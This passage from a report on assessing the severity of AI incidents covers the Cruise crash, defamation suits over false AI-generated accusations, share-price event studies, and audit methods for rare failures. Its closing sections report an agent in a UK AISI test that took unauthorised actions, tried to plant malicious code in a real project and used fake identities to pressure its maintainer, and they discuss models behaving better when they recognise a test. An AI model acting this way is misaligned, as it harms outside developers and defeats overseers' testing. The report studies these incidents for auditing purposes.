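The crash alone would probably have led to some restrictions, because it exposed a fault in software that other Cruise cars also used. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash, but by the DMV's account, regulators didn't know about the dragging at first, so the delay doesn't show that they would have tolerated it.

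The evidence is clearer that poor disclosure made things worse. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by senior leaders and employees. Nine people left in December over what Cruise called its deficient response. The chief executive, chief product officer and head of communications had also left by the time Cruise issued its statement. But the DMV had also questioned the cars' safety, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had told officials everything on the first morning.

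Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in 2022, before the crash, so GM might eventually have closed the business anyway. But after the suspension, Cruise stopped driving nationwide and never restarted its driverless taxi service, while rivals kept expanding. This made the competition that GM later cited harder to overcome.

The impact of about $478 million that GM disclosed to investors is therefore a better starting point for estimating the cost of the crash than everything GM had spent on Cruise. It leaves out any customers and investment that Cruise lost later.

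### False statements about people and firms

An AI incident can damage the reputation of other organisations as well as the one that runs the system. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. According to the complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), employees found a summary in September 2024 saying that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company says no such lawsuit existed.

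The first summary cited four sources, none of which supported the claim, according to the complaint. Two of them, the attorney general's April 2022 announcement and a news report about a lawsuit against other solar companies, did not mention Wolf River. Different searches produced different versions. One summary dated the lawsuit to 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third suggested that the company was among those that had settled.

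The complaint also says that Google's autocomplete suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". It quotes Google's explanation that these suggestions reflect real searches. If the false summaries led some people to search for a lawsuit, those searches could have prompted others to do the same. This would be a simple form of the social amplification that Kasperson and colleagues describe, though nobody has established that it happened here.

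PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that sales staff at a company suing Google over alleged AI libel noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a customer who allegedly ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the company's chief executive said the search result was false. The company claimed $24.7 million in damages for 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

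These are Wolf River's own figures, and no court has accepted them. $24.7 million would equal about 165 contracts at $150,000 each. But a contractor that loses a sale avoids the cost of the panels and labour, so the price of a cancelled contract overstates the loss. Some customers may also have cancelled for other reasons. To account for this, Wolf River would have to compare its cancellation rate with its earlier rate and with the rates of similar contractors.

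The courts have so far decided only where to hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled the request too late and sent the case back to state court. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on AI defamation, found no later ruling on the merits by 15 November 2026.

Private individuals can face similar accusations but, unlike businesses, may have no records to show what they lost. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, of Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. The answer also contained real details about his life, which could have made it more believable. According to the Oman Observer, Holmen said that some people think "there is no smoke without fire", and that he was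 most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) argues that OpenAI broke the EU's rule that personal data must be accurate. ChatGPT stopped repeating the accusation after OpenAI let it search the internet, but noyb said the false information remained in the system, according to Dawn (2025). The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending about 20 months after filing it.

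These accounts contain no evidence that anyone who knew Holmen received the same answer. An assessor should therefore record his distress as actual harm and the damage to his reputation as potential harm, as with the two ratings for the Moltbook database. The potential harm is grave because a person can't easily prove to every neighbour and employer that they were never convicted of murder.

Several other cases are further along, and their results differ.

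| Case | Latest reported step | Has a court decided that the company is liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Yes, it found OpenAI not liable |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | Settlement, August 2025 | No |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Judge refused to dismiss the case, July 2026 | No |
| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | Return to state court, January 2026 | No |
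| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Amended complaint, October 2026 | No |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Temporary injunction against Google, which said in June 2026 that it would appeal | Yes, in a ruling that was not final |

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. According to 報新聞, the court's reasons for ruling against Walters included that the journalist had not believed the claim and a reasonable reader in his position would not have either. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had been harmed.

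Google's AI-written summaries wrongly linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026). Google argued before a Munich court that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. According to Connor, the court rejected this argument because the summary was a complete statement in its own right and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal.

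Both courts considered whether people would believe the false statement, which is also the right question when estimating reputational damage. In the Illinois case, James Keene says Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he says he told Google they were wrong. If so, the number of people who saw the claims after his warning would help show how much of the damage Google could have prevented.

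### Measuring the loss in share prices

Researchers often estimate the damage to a listed company from its share price. They compare how the price moved around the incident with how it would normally have moved:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a company's shares usually move by 1.2 per cent when the market moves by 1 per cent. If the market falls by 2 per cent on the day of an incident, the expected return is −2.4 per cent. If the shares fall by 3 per cent, the abnormal return is the difference, −0.6 per cent, which for a company worth $50 billion is a loss of $300 million. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

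This method, known as an event study, works only if no other important news about the company arrives at the same time. It would not work for the Cruise case, because the DMV suspended the permits on the day GM published its quarterly earnings (Fortune, 2024), and the suspension's effect on GM's shares can't be separated from the effect of the earnings.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) examines AI incidents at five American firms, whose short-term cumulative abnormal returns averaged −21.04 per cent. Financial firms in general lost 0.13 per cent over three days, which suggests that the damage spread a little.

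Five firms are far too few to show how much value a firm typically loses after an AI incident. Their average loss of about 21 per cent could come from one firm losing 65 per cent and the other four losing 10 per cent each, so a buyer can't assume that a supplier would lose a fifth of its value after an AI failure. Firms with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flows than firms without them, but weak firms may be more likely to have incidents.

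Cyber incidents provide a larger sample. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022, identified from 106,248 news headlines. Over the three days centred on each incident, the average abnormal return was between −0.74 and −0.89 per cent, depending on the method. Earlier studies had found similar losses and treated them as statistically significant.

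The researchers corrected for two problems. Share prices become more volatile around an incident, so a large fall is less surprising than usual. Shares of similar companies also tend to move together, so the 167 incidents provide less evidence than 167 independent ones would. After both corrections, none of the average losses was statistically significant.

The second correction can have a large effect even if the correlation is tiny. For n returns with an average correlation of r, it divides the test statistic by

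√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation among these companies is 0.012, so with 126 returns the divisor is about 1.6. This correction may be too strict, because the formula treats the incidents as if they had happened on the same days, when most were months or years apart. Even without it, the strongest result would be about 1.9, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the finding narrowly survives.

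By a rough estimate, the corrected figures are compatible with anything from an average loss of a little over 2 per cent to a small gain, so the lack of a statistically significant result doesn't show that companies lost nothing.

Data breaches were the only type of incident with a clear loss, about 1.3 per cent. The average loss was $1.9 billion per breach but the median was $105 million, so a few very large losses account for most of the total. Maréchal and colleagues tested 11 types of incident, so one could easily look significant by chance. But an earlier study also found larger losses when outsiders gained access to confidential data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. An AI system that leaks customers' records may therefore cost its operator more than one that stops working for a day, although Maréchal and colleagues did not examine AI failures separately.

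Another limit of event studies is that they measure only what surprises investors. If investors already expect a company to have AI failures, its share price will already be lower and may hardly move when one occurs. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) looked for this effect around OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They sorted companies outside the technology industry by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, using these to measure how well a company manages risks such as data breaches.

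Over about two weeks, companies in the lowest fifth of ESG ratings had an average abnormal return of −2.9 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for those in the highest fifth. The link between ratings and returns was stronger among companies with more exposure to AI. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts didn't differ between the two groups, but options that protect against a crash in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with weak ratings. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding compensation for the risk of rare, severe losses. Their evidence is indirect, because an ESG rating is a crude measure of how a company manages AI and the study mainly concerns one date.

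### How long the damage lasts

In principle, a share price reflects all the profits that investors expect a company to make, so a fall over three days can include their forecast of lasting damage. But that forecast may be wrong, and three days is too short to find out. When Maréchal and colleagues looked at 11 days around each incident, the abnormal losses stopped within a few days, but the shares didn't clearly recover. The researchers couldn't tell whether investors had learned something about the companies' prospects or had only reacted briefly to the news.

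Longer windows capture too much, because many other things affect a company's share price in a year. Suppose a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 per cent a day. Random variation grows with the square root of the number of days, so it would be about 3.5 per cent over three days and 32 per cent over a 250-day trading year. Even an average across 100 companies would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points over the year.

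Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018, summarised by Maréchal and colleagues) found that companies with data breaches had one-year returns 3.5 per cent below those expected. Tosun (2021), by contrast, found a significant effect on share prices only on the day after a company announced a breach. The 3.5 per cent shortfall is close to the noise in the example, so a study needs several hundred companies to show such an effect convincingly. The 2018 study's findings about customers are easier to interpret. Banks with breaches lost a significant share of their deposits, and other companies had large falls in sales.

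Another approach is to compare the fall in a company's market value with the direct loss. If a bank loses $100 million to fraud and its market value falls by $250 million after adjusting for wider market movements, the remaining $150 million may be reputational damage. *Measuring Reputational Risk* (Perry and de Fontnouvelle, 2005) applied this method to financial firms. Market value fell by about the same amount as the loss when people or events outside the firm caused it, but by more than twice as much when the firm's own staff had committed fraud.

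That difference fits Slovic's idea of a signal, since fraud by staff suggests that controls are weak and more fraud may follow. Cummins, Lewis and Wei (2006) also found that American banks and insurers lost more in market value than they had reported in operational losses. But the extra fall includes whatever investors expect the firm to pay for fines, lawsuits and better controls, so calling all of it reputational damage overstates the loss of trust. These studies also track market value over short periods, so they show what investors expected, not how long customers stayed away.

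There is little direct evidence on how long distrust lasts after an AI incident, but an organisation can collect some of its own by tracking what people do. For two years after an incident, a benefits office could compare the share of eligible people who apply, or the number who ask for a human decision, with the figures for a similar city. If applications fell for three months and then returned to normal, the public's loss of confidence was brief. If they were still low after two years, some people in need would probably be going without help.

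### When harm gets no publicity

Critics can object that reputational damage measures publicity instead of harm. Cruise's car severely injured one person and made news around the world. The Dutch childcare benefits affair ruined many families in the years before journalists exposed it, while barely damaging the Tax Authority's reputation. Publicity can also be damaging when an incident does little harm. For example, the city of Toyooka suspended its bus service after a collision that injured nobody.

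Research on financial penalties also supports the objection. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo found that when British authorities announced penalties for misconduct, the companies lost on average almost nine times as much in market value as they paid in penalties. But these reputational losses occurred only when the misconduct harmed people who dealt with the company, such as customers and investors. When it harmed third parties, the share price if anything rose slightly.

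Many people harmed by AI systems are third parties rather than customers of the supplier. A hiring program's supplier sells to employers, so rejected applicants can't take their business elsewhere. Someone a chatbot falsely accuses of murder may never have used it. In such cases, the supplier may lose very little even if the public learns what happened.

Reputational damage is a poor measure of how badly an AI incident hurt people, but organisations still have reason to consider it. If the damage causes a supplier to collapse, its buyers may have to replace it. A public office needs people to trust it enough to ask for help. Organisations should record reputational damage separately from harm to people.

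Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system to recommend doses of a drug. In each, a wrong recommendation leaves one patient with permanent kidney damage. The first hospital reports the error publicly and loses $20 million in compensation and business, while staff at the second tell no one.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient | Permanent kidney damage | Permanent kidney damage |
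| Who knows about the error | The public | A few members of staff |
| Hospital's loss so far | $20 million | None |
| Possible further loss | Mostly known already | Claims, penalties and loss of trust if the concealment comes out |

A single score that included the hospital's own losses would make the second injury look less severe and reward staff for hiding it. Recording those losses separately gives both injuries the same severity rating. A zero for the second hospital's reputational damage means only that nobody outside has reacted yet.

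Fear of scandal may not be enough to make an organisation disclose an AI incident. Suppose a hospital would lose $20 million by reporting an error and $100 million if it were caught hiding it. Hiding the error has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. The chance may well be lower, because many errors in a patient's treatment are hard for outsiders to detect.

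Some reputational losses should be recorded as harm to people. False accusations against Holmen or Keene harm those men, regardless of the effect on OpenAI or Google. If distrust of a benefits office leads eligible families to stop applying, their lost income is an indirect harm of the original incident.

The record should also show when the organisation learned of an injury, whom it told and when. For Cruise, it would have shown that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met officials the next day.

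## How audits can find rare, severe failures

Incident records cover only harm that has already happened. Auditors also want to find severe failures before anyone gets hurt, but a low failure rate in testing is weak evidence that no severe failures exist.

Suppose a benefits office tests two models that write letters to claimants. The first puts a date in the wrong format in 1 per cent of its letters. The second wrongly tells claimants in 0.1 per cent of its letters that they have no right to appeal, and some of them lose their income as a result. The office could start using the first model now and fix the dates later, but it shouldn't let the second send letters that nobody has checked, even though the second fails a tenth as often.

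### Why tests miss failures that users meet

A severe failure may be too rare to appear in testing. The table shows what to expect from a failure that happens once in a million uses, if each use is independent.

| Number of tests or uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

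If a failure occurs once in a million uses, an auditor who runs 10,000 tests has about a 99% chance of missing it. Over 10 million uses, it will happen about ten times on average, and almost certainly at least once.

Testing each request once can also miss failures, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may respond differently the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first took one response per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then drew 10,000 random responses to each request and used another model to judge which were harmful.

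| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 tries per request.

Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm for 63 per cent of requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but auditors should still have people read the responses a judge flags. Every request also counts equally in the results, although one asks for fake reviews of a rival bar and another for ways to poison a neighbour's dog.

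### Sampling more from risky cases

Drawing millions of random samples is usually too expensive. Importance sampling needs far fewer because the auditor draws more from the cases where failures are likely, then corrects for this oversampling.

Suppose the benefits office handles a million claims a year, and 10,000 of them come from people who share a name with another claimant. The auditor suspects that the system confuses these people and stops the wrong person's payments. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about ten claims from this group. The auditor instead checks 500 claims from people with shared names and 500 from everyone else. The first group has ten wrongly stopped payments, and the second has none.

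Ten errors in 1,000 claims looks like a rate of 1 per cent, but this is far too high, because half the sample came from 1 per cent of the claims. To correct it, the auditor multiplies each error by the group's share of all claims divided by its share of the sample:

estimated rate = 10 × (0.01 / 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0002

This is one claim in 5,000, or about 200 a year. The estimate covers only the suspected problem. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 500 other claims still allows an error rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or nearly 6,000 wrongly stopped payments a year from causes the auditor didn't suspect.

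A language model's responses don't come sorted into risky and ordinary groups. Angell and colleagues therefore made an unsafe version of each model, which gives harmful responses more often:

1. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusing.
2. They partly removed this pattern, so that the model refused less often.
3. They tried different strengths of the change, and ways of blending the unsafe version with the original, on a tenth of the requests. They kept the combination that promised the steadiest estimates.
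4. They drew responses from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it.

The estimate is the average, over all the responses drawn, of

(probability of the response from the original / probability from the unsafe version) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

If a harmful response is 50 times as likely from the unsafe version, for example, it counts as a fiftieth of a harmful response.

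The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses drawn directly from the original model would include no harmful response 95 per cent of the time. The method also did at least as well as direct sampling in measuring how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

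The paper plots the errors but gives no single figure for their size. The comparison is also less precise for the rarest failures, because the direct estimates are uncertain. A single harmful response in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found nothing, which was most of the requests for Phi-4 and Olmo. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which 10,000 direct samples can't confirm.

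The method can also miss a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the sample. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a buyer of a closed model would need the supplier, or an auditor with special access, to run it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before responding.

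### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. In one case, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02 per cent to 45 per cent. The rewordings mostly kept the original meaning and weren't meant to trick the model.

A direct check on 100 of the requests supported this result. Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B each request 100 times in its original wording and 100 times in its riskiest rewording. The model gave at least one harmful response to 11 per cent of the original requests and 61 per cent of the reworded ones. An auditor who tests one wording may therefore learn little about how the model will respond when thousands of users ask the same question in their own words.

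### Searching step by step

Auditors who can't look inside a model can still search for rare failures by working towards them in stages. Eshra and colleagues used this approach to measure how often models produce extremely long responses, which can be costly for whoever runs the models. Their method, RareTrap, needs only a model's input and output text.

The program starts with 1,000 randomly generated prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the new response is still longer than the cutoff for the top 100. It keeps the top tenth of the new set and repeats the process until enough responses reach the target length.

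For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was 20,000 tokens, or word fragments. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about 34 per cent of the final set reached the target. Each of the first three stages kept one prompt in ten, so the estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two such responses, too few to measure the rate well or to study what triggers them. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 per cent after 1,900 evaluations.

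Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models, measuring repetitive responses as well as long ones. They checked four of these estimates against direct sampling, running RareTrap five times for each. The five-run average always fell within the 95 per cent interval from direct sampling. This agreement is encouraging, but the checks didn't cover much rarer failures, and the researchers limit their accuracy claims to the range they checked.

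The results also depend heavily on the prompts. RareTrap assembles each prompt from 40 word fragments drawn from a chosen language model's vocabulary, so the prompts needn't resemble anything a person would type. Switching vocabularies changed some estimates more than fiftyfold. One in 3,000 is therefore not the rate Claude's users would experience. The researchers intend their estimates for comparing models on the same set of prompts.

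A search of this kind needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length rises this way, but a label of "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't show which harmless responses came closest to being harmful. An auditor looking for dangerous medical advice could use a severity scale instead, as long as milder errors lead towards severe ones. If mild and severe errors have separate causes, the search may never reach the severe ones.

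### Extrapolating from the worst results

Auditors also need to know about requests they haven't tried. Suppose 999 of 1,000 tested requests have less than a 10 per cent chance of producing a harmful response. If new requests come from the same source, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 exceeds that level is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

Angell and colleagues applied this formula to the 7,725 reworded requests, using 30 per cent of them to predict the worst risks among the other 70 per cent. The predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would probably be harder.

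The formula also can't predict anything worse than the auditor has already seen. If none of the 1,000 requests had exceeded 10 per cent, the formula would give a later request zero chance of doing so. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods, deals with this by extrapolating from the largest observations.

Suppose that of 1,000 tested requests, 100 have a risk above one in 100,000, ten have a risk above one in 10,000, and one has a risk above one in 1,000. Each time the threshold rises tenfold, a tenth as many requests exceed it. If this pattern continues, about one request in 10,000 will have a risk above 1 per cent, and a million new requests will include about 100 of them. The estimate is weak because it assumes the pattern continues, and none of the tested requests has a risk that high.

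Jones and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, made forecasts of this kind in 2025. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's group avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of a particular prewritten harmful response as a stand-in for the overall risk. Importance sampling could measure that risk more directly.

All these estimates apply to the source that the requests came from. OpenAI tests models on conversations that resemble real use, which makes the rates easier to apply to a product. Eshra and colleagues point out that this method is still less precise when failures are very rare, so auditors may need realistic conversations for common failures and a targeted search for severe ones.

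### Tests that grade severity

Some tests count failures and also rate how severe each one is. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 3,801 harmful requests that combine text with an image. GPT-4o rated the harm in each response from 0 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm; 4 to 6 mean irreversible but non-fatal harm; and 7 to 10 mean fatal or catastrophic harm.

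| Model | Harmful responses | Average severity of those responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-235B | 11.3% | 6.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 11.9% | 4.8 |

Qwen looks slightly safer by the number of harmful responses. Multiplying the two columns gives 0.69 severity points per request for Qwen and 0.57 for Claude, so Claude looks safer when severity is included.

The models responded harmfully to the most dangerous requests only somewhat less often than to the least dangerous. On average, they did so for about 31 per cent of requests in the lowest band of severity, 23 per cent in the middle band and 24 per cent in the highest.

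Shi and colleagues average severity over harmful responses alone, so their measure has the same weakness as AIH. Fixing a model's minor failures would raise its score.

An average can also hide the worst case. A model with 98 responses at severity 2 and two at severity 10 has an average of 2.16, while a model with 100 responses at severity 3 has an average of 3. The first model looks better, but only it gave responses that could kill someone. An auditor should report the number of responses at each level and describe the worst ones. Expected shortfall, here the average severity of the worst 5 per cent of responses, would rank the first model as worse.

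Shi and colleagues' overall score makes severe failures even harder to see, because it also gives credit for relevant responses and refusals. A model that gave a maximally severe response to one request in 100 would lose only about a third of a point out of 100.

The severity ratings also need checking. GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 92 per cent of severity comparisons, but these comparisons tested how it ranked responses, not how it scored them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser that found almost no agreement between different language models on absolute scores, even though each model was consistent with itself. An auditor who uses a cutoff such as 7 out of 10 therefore needs human experts to check the responses that score near it.

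Auditors also have to decide how to rate a failure when experts disagree about its severity. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated harmful medical suggestions on the World Health Organization's five levels, from no harm to death. When two clinicians disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe rating. This makes the study less likely to underrate a dangerous suggestion, but it raises the ratings overall, so auditors who do the same should disclose it.

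### Safety for different users

The same response can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then rated each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without the person's profile and once with it.

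Without a user profile, the judge's average score was around 5, or "safe". When the judge knew that the user was highly vulnerable, the average fell to around 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Scores for the least vulnerable users stayed the same or rose.

In a second experiment, the researchers included as many as five facts about the user in the question, so that the model could adapt its advice. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point lower than when the judge didn't know who was asking.

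The researchers didn't check the judge against human experts, and it might mark advice down simply because a profile mentions debt and illness. The drop appeared for all three models and both subjects, but the same judge rated everything, so a bias in the judge could produce the same pattern. The study gives auditors good reason to test advice on different kinds of users, but its two-point gap is at best a rough estimate.

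An average across users would hide a gap like this. If 10 per cent of users are highly vulnerable and the advice they receive scores 3, while the advice everyone else receives scores 5, the average is 4.8, which still rounds to "safe".

### When doing nothing is harmful

Many safety tests reward a model for refusing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can be a mistake in medicine. Its benchmark uses 100 real cases in which a doctor asked a specialist for written advice, plus 1,000 variations. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm they would do.

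If a doctor had followed an AI system's recommendations exactly, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases could have ended in severe harm, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. An audit that looked only for dangerous statements would have missed these omissions. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, so even the worst system was better than one that always refused.

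Wu and colleagues combine two measures into an overall score. Precision is the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that it recommended, with more severe errors counting for more in both. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The combined score is low if either measure is low, so a system can't score well by saying almost nothing or by recommending everything. Wu and colleagues also report the rate of severe errors separately, so a hospital can see that rate without accepting the weights.

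In a randomised study, 101 doctors did better with AI than without it. But they often left out useful recommendations from the AI, and they still scored lower than many of the AI systems alone. An auditor who tests only the software will miss such errors, so the audit should also include the people who will use it.

### Replaying a near miss

Sometimes an AI does something severe in a test that wasn't looking for it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

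AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for that rate would be roughly 10 to 35 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than that because the runs weren't fully independent: some agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier agent.

The rate of the most serious act is harder to estimate. One occurrence in 43 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one run in 1,700 to one in eight. Investigators can narrow this range by restoring the situation just before the act, letting the model continue many times, and counting how often it repeats the act.

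Suppose investigators replay a model 200 times from one point in a run, and it repeats a harmful act in 30 of the replays. The rate from that point is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 21 per cent. If 2 per cent of all runs reach that point, the model reaches it and then commits the act in about 0.3 per cent of runs. Investigators have to estimate the 2 per cent from the original runs or from new ones, because every replay starts at that point.

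Investigators can also change one detail at a time to look for a cause. In October, AISI published a follow-up investigation into why Mythos 5 carried out the attack. The agent may have attacked because it believed it was in a fictional test, a possibility AISI had left open in its first report of the incident. To test an explanation like this, investigators could tell the model in half of the replays that its target is a real, unrelated person. If it attacked just as often, the explanation would seem less likely.

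Auditors can also use replays to compare models. If a newer model attacks less often, it may be safer, or it may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

AISI found no real harm from the incident, so a count that ignored near misses would leave it out. An assessor should still rank it high because the malicious code could have reached people who used the project, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

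If reviewers catch 90 per cent of such attempts, we would expect about one successful attempt for every nine near misses. A single catch is weak evidence that reviewers are this reliable, because reviewers who caught only half of attempts would still have an even chance of catching any one of them.

AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely this behaviour is elsewhere. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. But agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

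Auditors can search old records for similar events that nobody noticed. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. After four incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

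Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but there are only four of them. A search that misses almost half of all incidents would still have about a 10 per cent chance of finding all four.

### An audit sequence

An auditor can combine these methods in six steps.

1. List the grave harms that the system could cause in its intended use, including harm from doing nothing. Ask the people who could suffer them.
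2. Search for each harm separately. Use risky cases, different wordings, vulnerable users and repeated tries. The aim at this stage is to find out whether the failure can happen, so the tests don't need to be typical.
3. Estimate how often each failure would happen in normal use, and give a range. Correct for any deliberate focus on risky cases, then convert the rate into a number of events per year. If the search found nothing, give the number of attempts and the highest rate that this result allows.
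4. Review near misses and complaints. Group them by cause, rate what could have happened separately from what did, and replay the most serious ones where possible.
5. Report the worst credible outcome next to the average. An outcome is credible if the auditor can explain how it would happen and why existing safeguards might not stop it, which excludes disasters that someone has merely imagined.
6. Say what the audit didn't test, such as other languages, long conversations or later versions of the software.

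For the benefits office with the shared names, the first page of the report might look like this.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How often does the system make any error? | In about 0.3% of claims, mostly a payment one day late |
| What is the worst credible outcome? | It stops the wrong person's payments, and a family loses its home |
| How often does it stop payments because of a shared name? | About 200 times a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 370 |
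| How often does it stop payments wrongly for other reasons? | Never in 500 claims, which still allows up to about 6,000 cases a year |
| Were there any near misses? | Clerks caught 14 mistaken matches last year before a payment stopped |
| What did the audit not test? | Claims in other languages, and any software update after June |

The office can start fixing the problem with shared names immediately. It also has reason to check more of the other claims, because many payments could still be stopping for reasons nobody has thought of. Checking another 3,000 of these claims without finding an error would lower the upper estimate of such cases from about 6,000 a year to about 850.

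## Using severity when buying an AI system

A buyer usually has to choose an AI system before using it, and most of the evidence comes from suppliers who want the contract. The table shows where severity affects the decision.

| Stage | What the buyer needs to ask |
|---|---|
| Define the use | What is the worst credible outcome, and who would suffer it? |
| Decide whether to buy | Could a safeguard prevent that outcome, and could people recover from it? |
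| Question suppliers | How often has it happened or nearly happened, and how would the supplier know? |
| Score the bids | Which weaknesses should rule out a supplier whatever its other scores? |
| Agree the contract | Who must act, and who pays, if it happens? |
| Monitor | Which single event should stop the system? |
| Renew or leave | Would a failure now be worse than when we bought the system? |

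### Defining the use

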